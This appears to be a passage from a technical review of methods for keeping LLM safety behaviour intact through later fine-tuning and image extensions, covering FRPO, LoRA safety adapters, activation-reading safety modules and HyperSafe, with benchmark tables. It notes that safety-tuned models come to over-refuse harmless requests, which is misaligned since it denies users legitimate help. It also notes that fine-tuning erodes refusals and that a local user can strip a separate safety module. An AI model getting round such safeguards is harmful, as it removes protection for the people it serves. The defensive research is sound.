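A backbone's original developer may be able to make its refusals harder to erase. Sabbaghi and colleagues call their method for this Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward r of the model's answers. FRPO considers every model Q within a KL divergence of ρ from the current model π, and tries to raise the reward of the worst one:

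maximize over π: the lowest average r of any Q with KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ

Nobody could train and test all those models. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that the problem reduces to a calculation on the current model's own answers:

score = −λ log(average of e^(−r/λ))

A small λ makes the score depend more on the worst answers, and a very large λ turns it back into the ordinary average. FRPO also keeps the usual penalty for moving far from the model as it was before safety training.

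Suppose model A always gives answers worth 0.9, while model B gives answers worth 1.0 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest. B has the higher average, 0.95, but with λ = 0.2, A scores 0.90 and B only 0.58. Later training could make B's rare bad answers common, a risk that A avoids because it gives no bad answers.

They safety-trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO, a standard method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca or school mathematics. The FRPO models lost less of their safety than the GRPO models in both cases, although Mistral's still fell noticeably after the mathematics training. The two Mistral models solved about the same share of mathematics problems afterwards (56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO), so FRPO didn't protect safety by making the model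 learn less.

The same method also helped preserve a skill unrelated to safety. Two versions of a mathematics model both scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. After training on programming, the GRPO version fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO version to 64.5%, although their programming scores were nearly equal.

FRPO has two likely weak points. It estimates the worst case from eight sampled answers to each prompt, so the sample will seldom include a harmful answer that the model gives once in ten thousand attempts. It also protects only against changes of limited size. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ for divergences of up to about 0.3 per token, because most of their text fine-tuning stayed below that level and models that exceeded it stopped being useful. They didn't test image training, which could move a model further, and the method doesn't train a model to refuse requests made in pictures.

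FRPO can also be combined with rehearsal. When the mathematics training included the model's own new answers to 5% of the safety prompts, the FRPO model kept more of its safety than the GRPO model did with the same addition.

### Adding safety with a low-rank adapter

If a developer could store safety in a small, separate set of weights, they might be able to reattach it after each extension. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, using either full fine-tuning or a low-rank adapter. These runs included no ordinary examples.

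| Model | Safety training | ASR, WildJailbreak | MMLU (general knowledge) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
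| Mistral 7B | None added | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

The adapters made all three models much safer and lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores by about one point on each ability test. Mistral lost more general knowledge. The MMLU scores of the fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral probably collapsed because of refusals as well as lost knowledge, since Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless instructions. The table has no test of over-refusal, so the adapters may have a drawback that these scores don't measure.

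Mou and colleagues attribute the result to the direction of the LoRA update. The update's main input directions had a similarity of less than 0.1 to those of the original weights, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning, so it should interfere less with existing abilities. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a low similarity is unremarkable in itself. The paper's comparison with adapters for finance and programming is better evidence, because those adapters overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage to general abilities.

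Other studies suggest that the loss of usefulness isn't always small. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* found that a rank-1 adapter was enough to make reasoning models safe, but that LoRA didn't balance safety and usefulness well on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. The paper attributes this to the simpler abilities of chat models. Mou and colleagues' results on larger chat models don't fit that explanation well, so model size may matter too.

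### A module that reads the backbone's activations

A low-rank adapter still changes the computation for every prompt while it is switched on. In Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, researchers at Apple describe a module that reads the backbone's activations without altering them. It can act as a classifier that flags unsafe prompts, or it can produce its own scores for the next token. In the second case, the system combines the two sets of scores:

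p = softmax(m × z_backbone + (1 − m) × z_safety)

Each z is a list of scores, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and m sets how much weight the backbone's scores get. Suppose the backbone scores a refusal word 0 and a compliant word 2, which makes refusal 12% likely. If the safety module scores the same words 3 and 0, then with m = 0.5 the combined scores are 1.5 and 1, and refusal becomes 62% likely.

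The most effective versions pair a classifier with a safety module. The classifier reads the prompt first, and the system uses the backbone alone unless the classifier labels the prompt unsafe. The safety module is either a small side network that adjusts the backbone's token scores or a retrained copy of the backbone's last two layers. Krishna and colleagues tested these versions on Zephyr 7B, a chat model without explicit safety training.

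| Version | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | MMLU (general knowledge) | StrongREJECT (harmfulness, lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (safe answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% |
| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% |
| Side network | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% |
| Copied layers | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% |

The side network was at least as safe as the LoRA version and preserved more general ability, while adding less than 2% to the computation. The copied layers preserved even more of it but were less safe. LoRA safety training lowered the general knowledge score by five points here, much more than Mou and colleagues found for Qwen and Llama. This may be because Zephyr is based on Mistral, which also lost the most in their experiments, but the training data and method differed too.

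The design depends on the classifier, because a harmful prompt that it labels safe goes to a backbone with no protection. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also easily remove the separate module.

### After the backbone changes or receives images

Whether a separate safety module would still work after an extension depends first on what the extension changes. If the extension adds a connector and leaves the backbone frozen, text-only prompts produce the same activations as before, so the module would work the same way on them. The same is true if the extension adds cross-attention layers that text-only prompts skip.

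If the extension changes the backbone's weights, the module receives activations unlike those it was trained on. Krishna and colleagues note that LoRA changes all of a model's intermediate activations, and in Lee and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, the deeper layers' activations on harmful questions were very different from the original model's. Developers can also add a safety adapter's update to weights that image training has changed, but the layers would then receive inputs that the adapter wasn't trained on. Mou and colleagues compared the safety update with the original weights, so their comparison doesn't show that the safety update would be independent of a later image update.

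There is some evidence that separate safety modules can work with altered models. *HyperSafe* (2026) uses a safety network 3% to 4% as large as the backbone. Fine-tuning with LoRA had raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. The safety network brought the rate below 1% on 12 datasets and kept task accuracy within a point. These were text tasks, so the result is stronger evidence about retaining safety behavior than about transferring it.

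Even if the backbone never changes, any image can shift its activations. A safety module trained only on text could then make the model refuse harmless images, as happened with Gemma 3 4B when D'Incà and colleagues amplified a text refusal direction, or it could miss harmful ones. The module would probably need training on both kinds of image. A developer could keep the original module for text-only prompts and train a second one for prompts with images, so that errors in the second couldn't affect behavior on text-only prompts.
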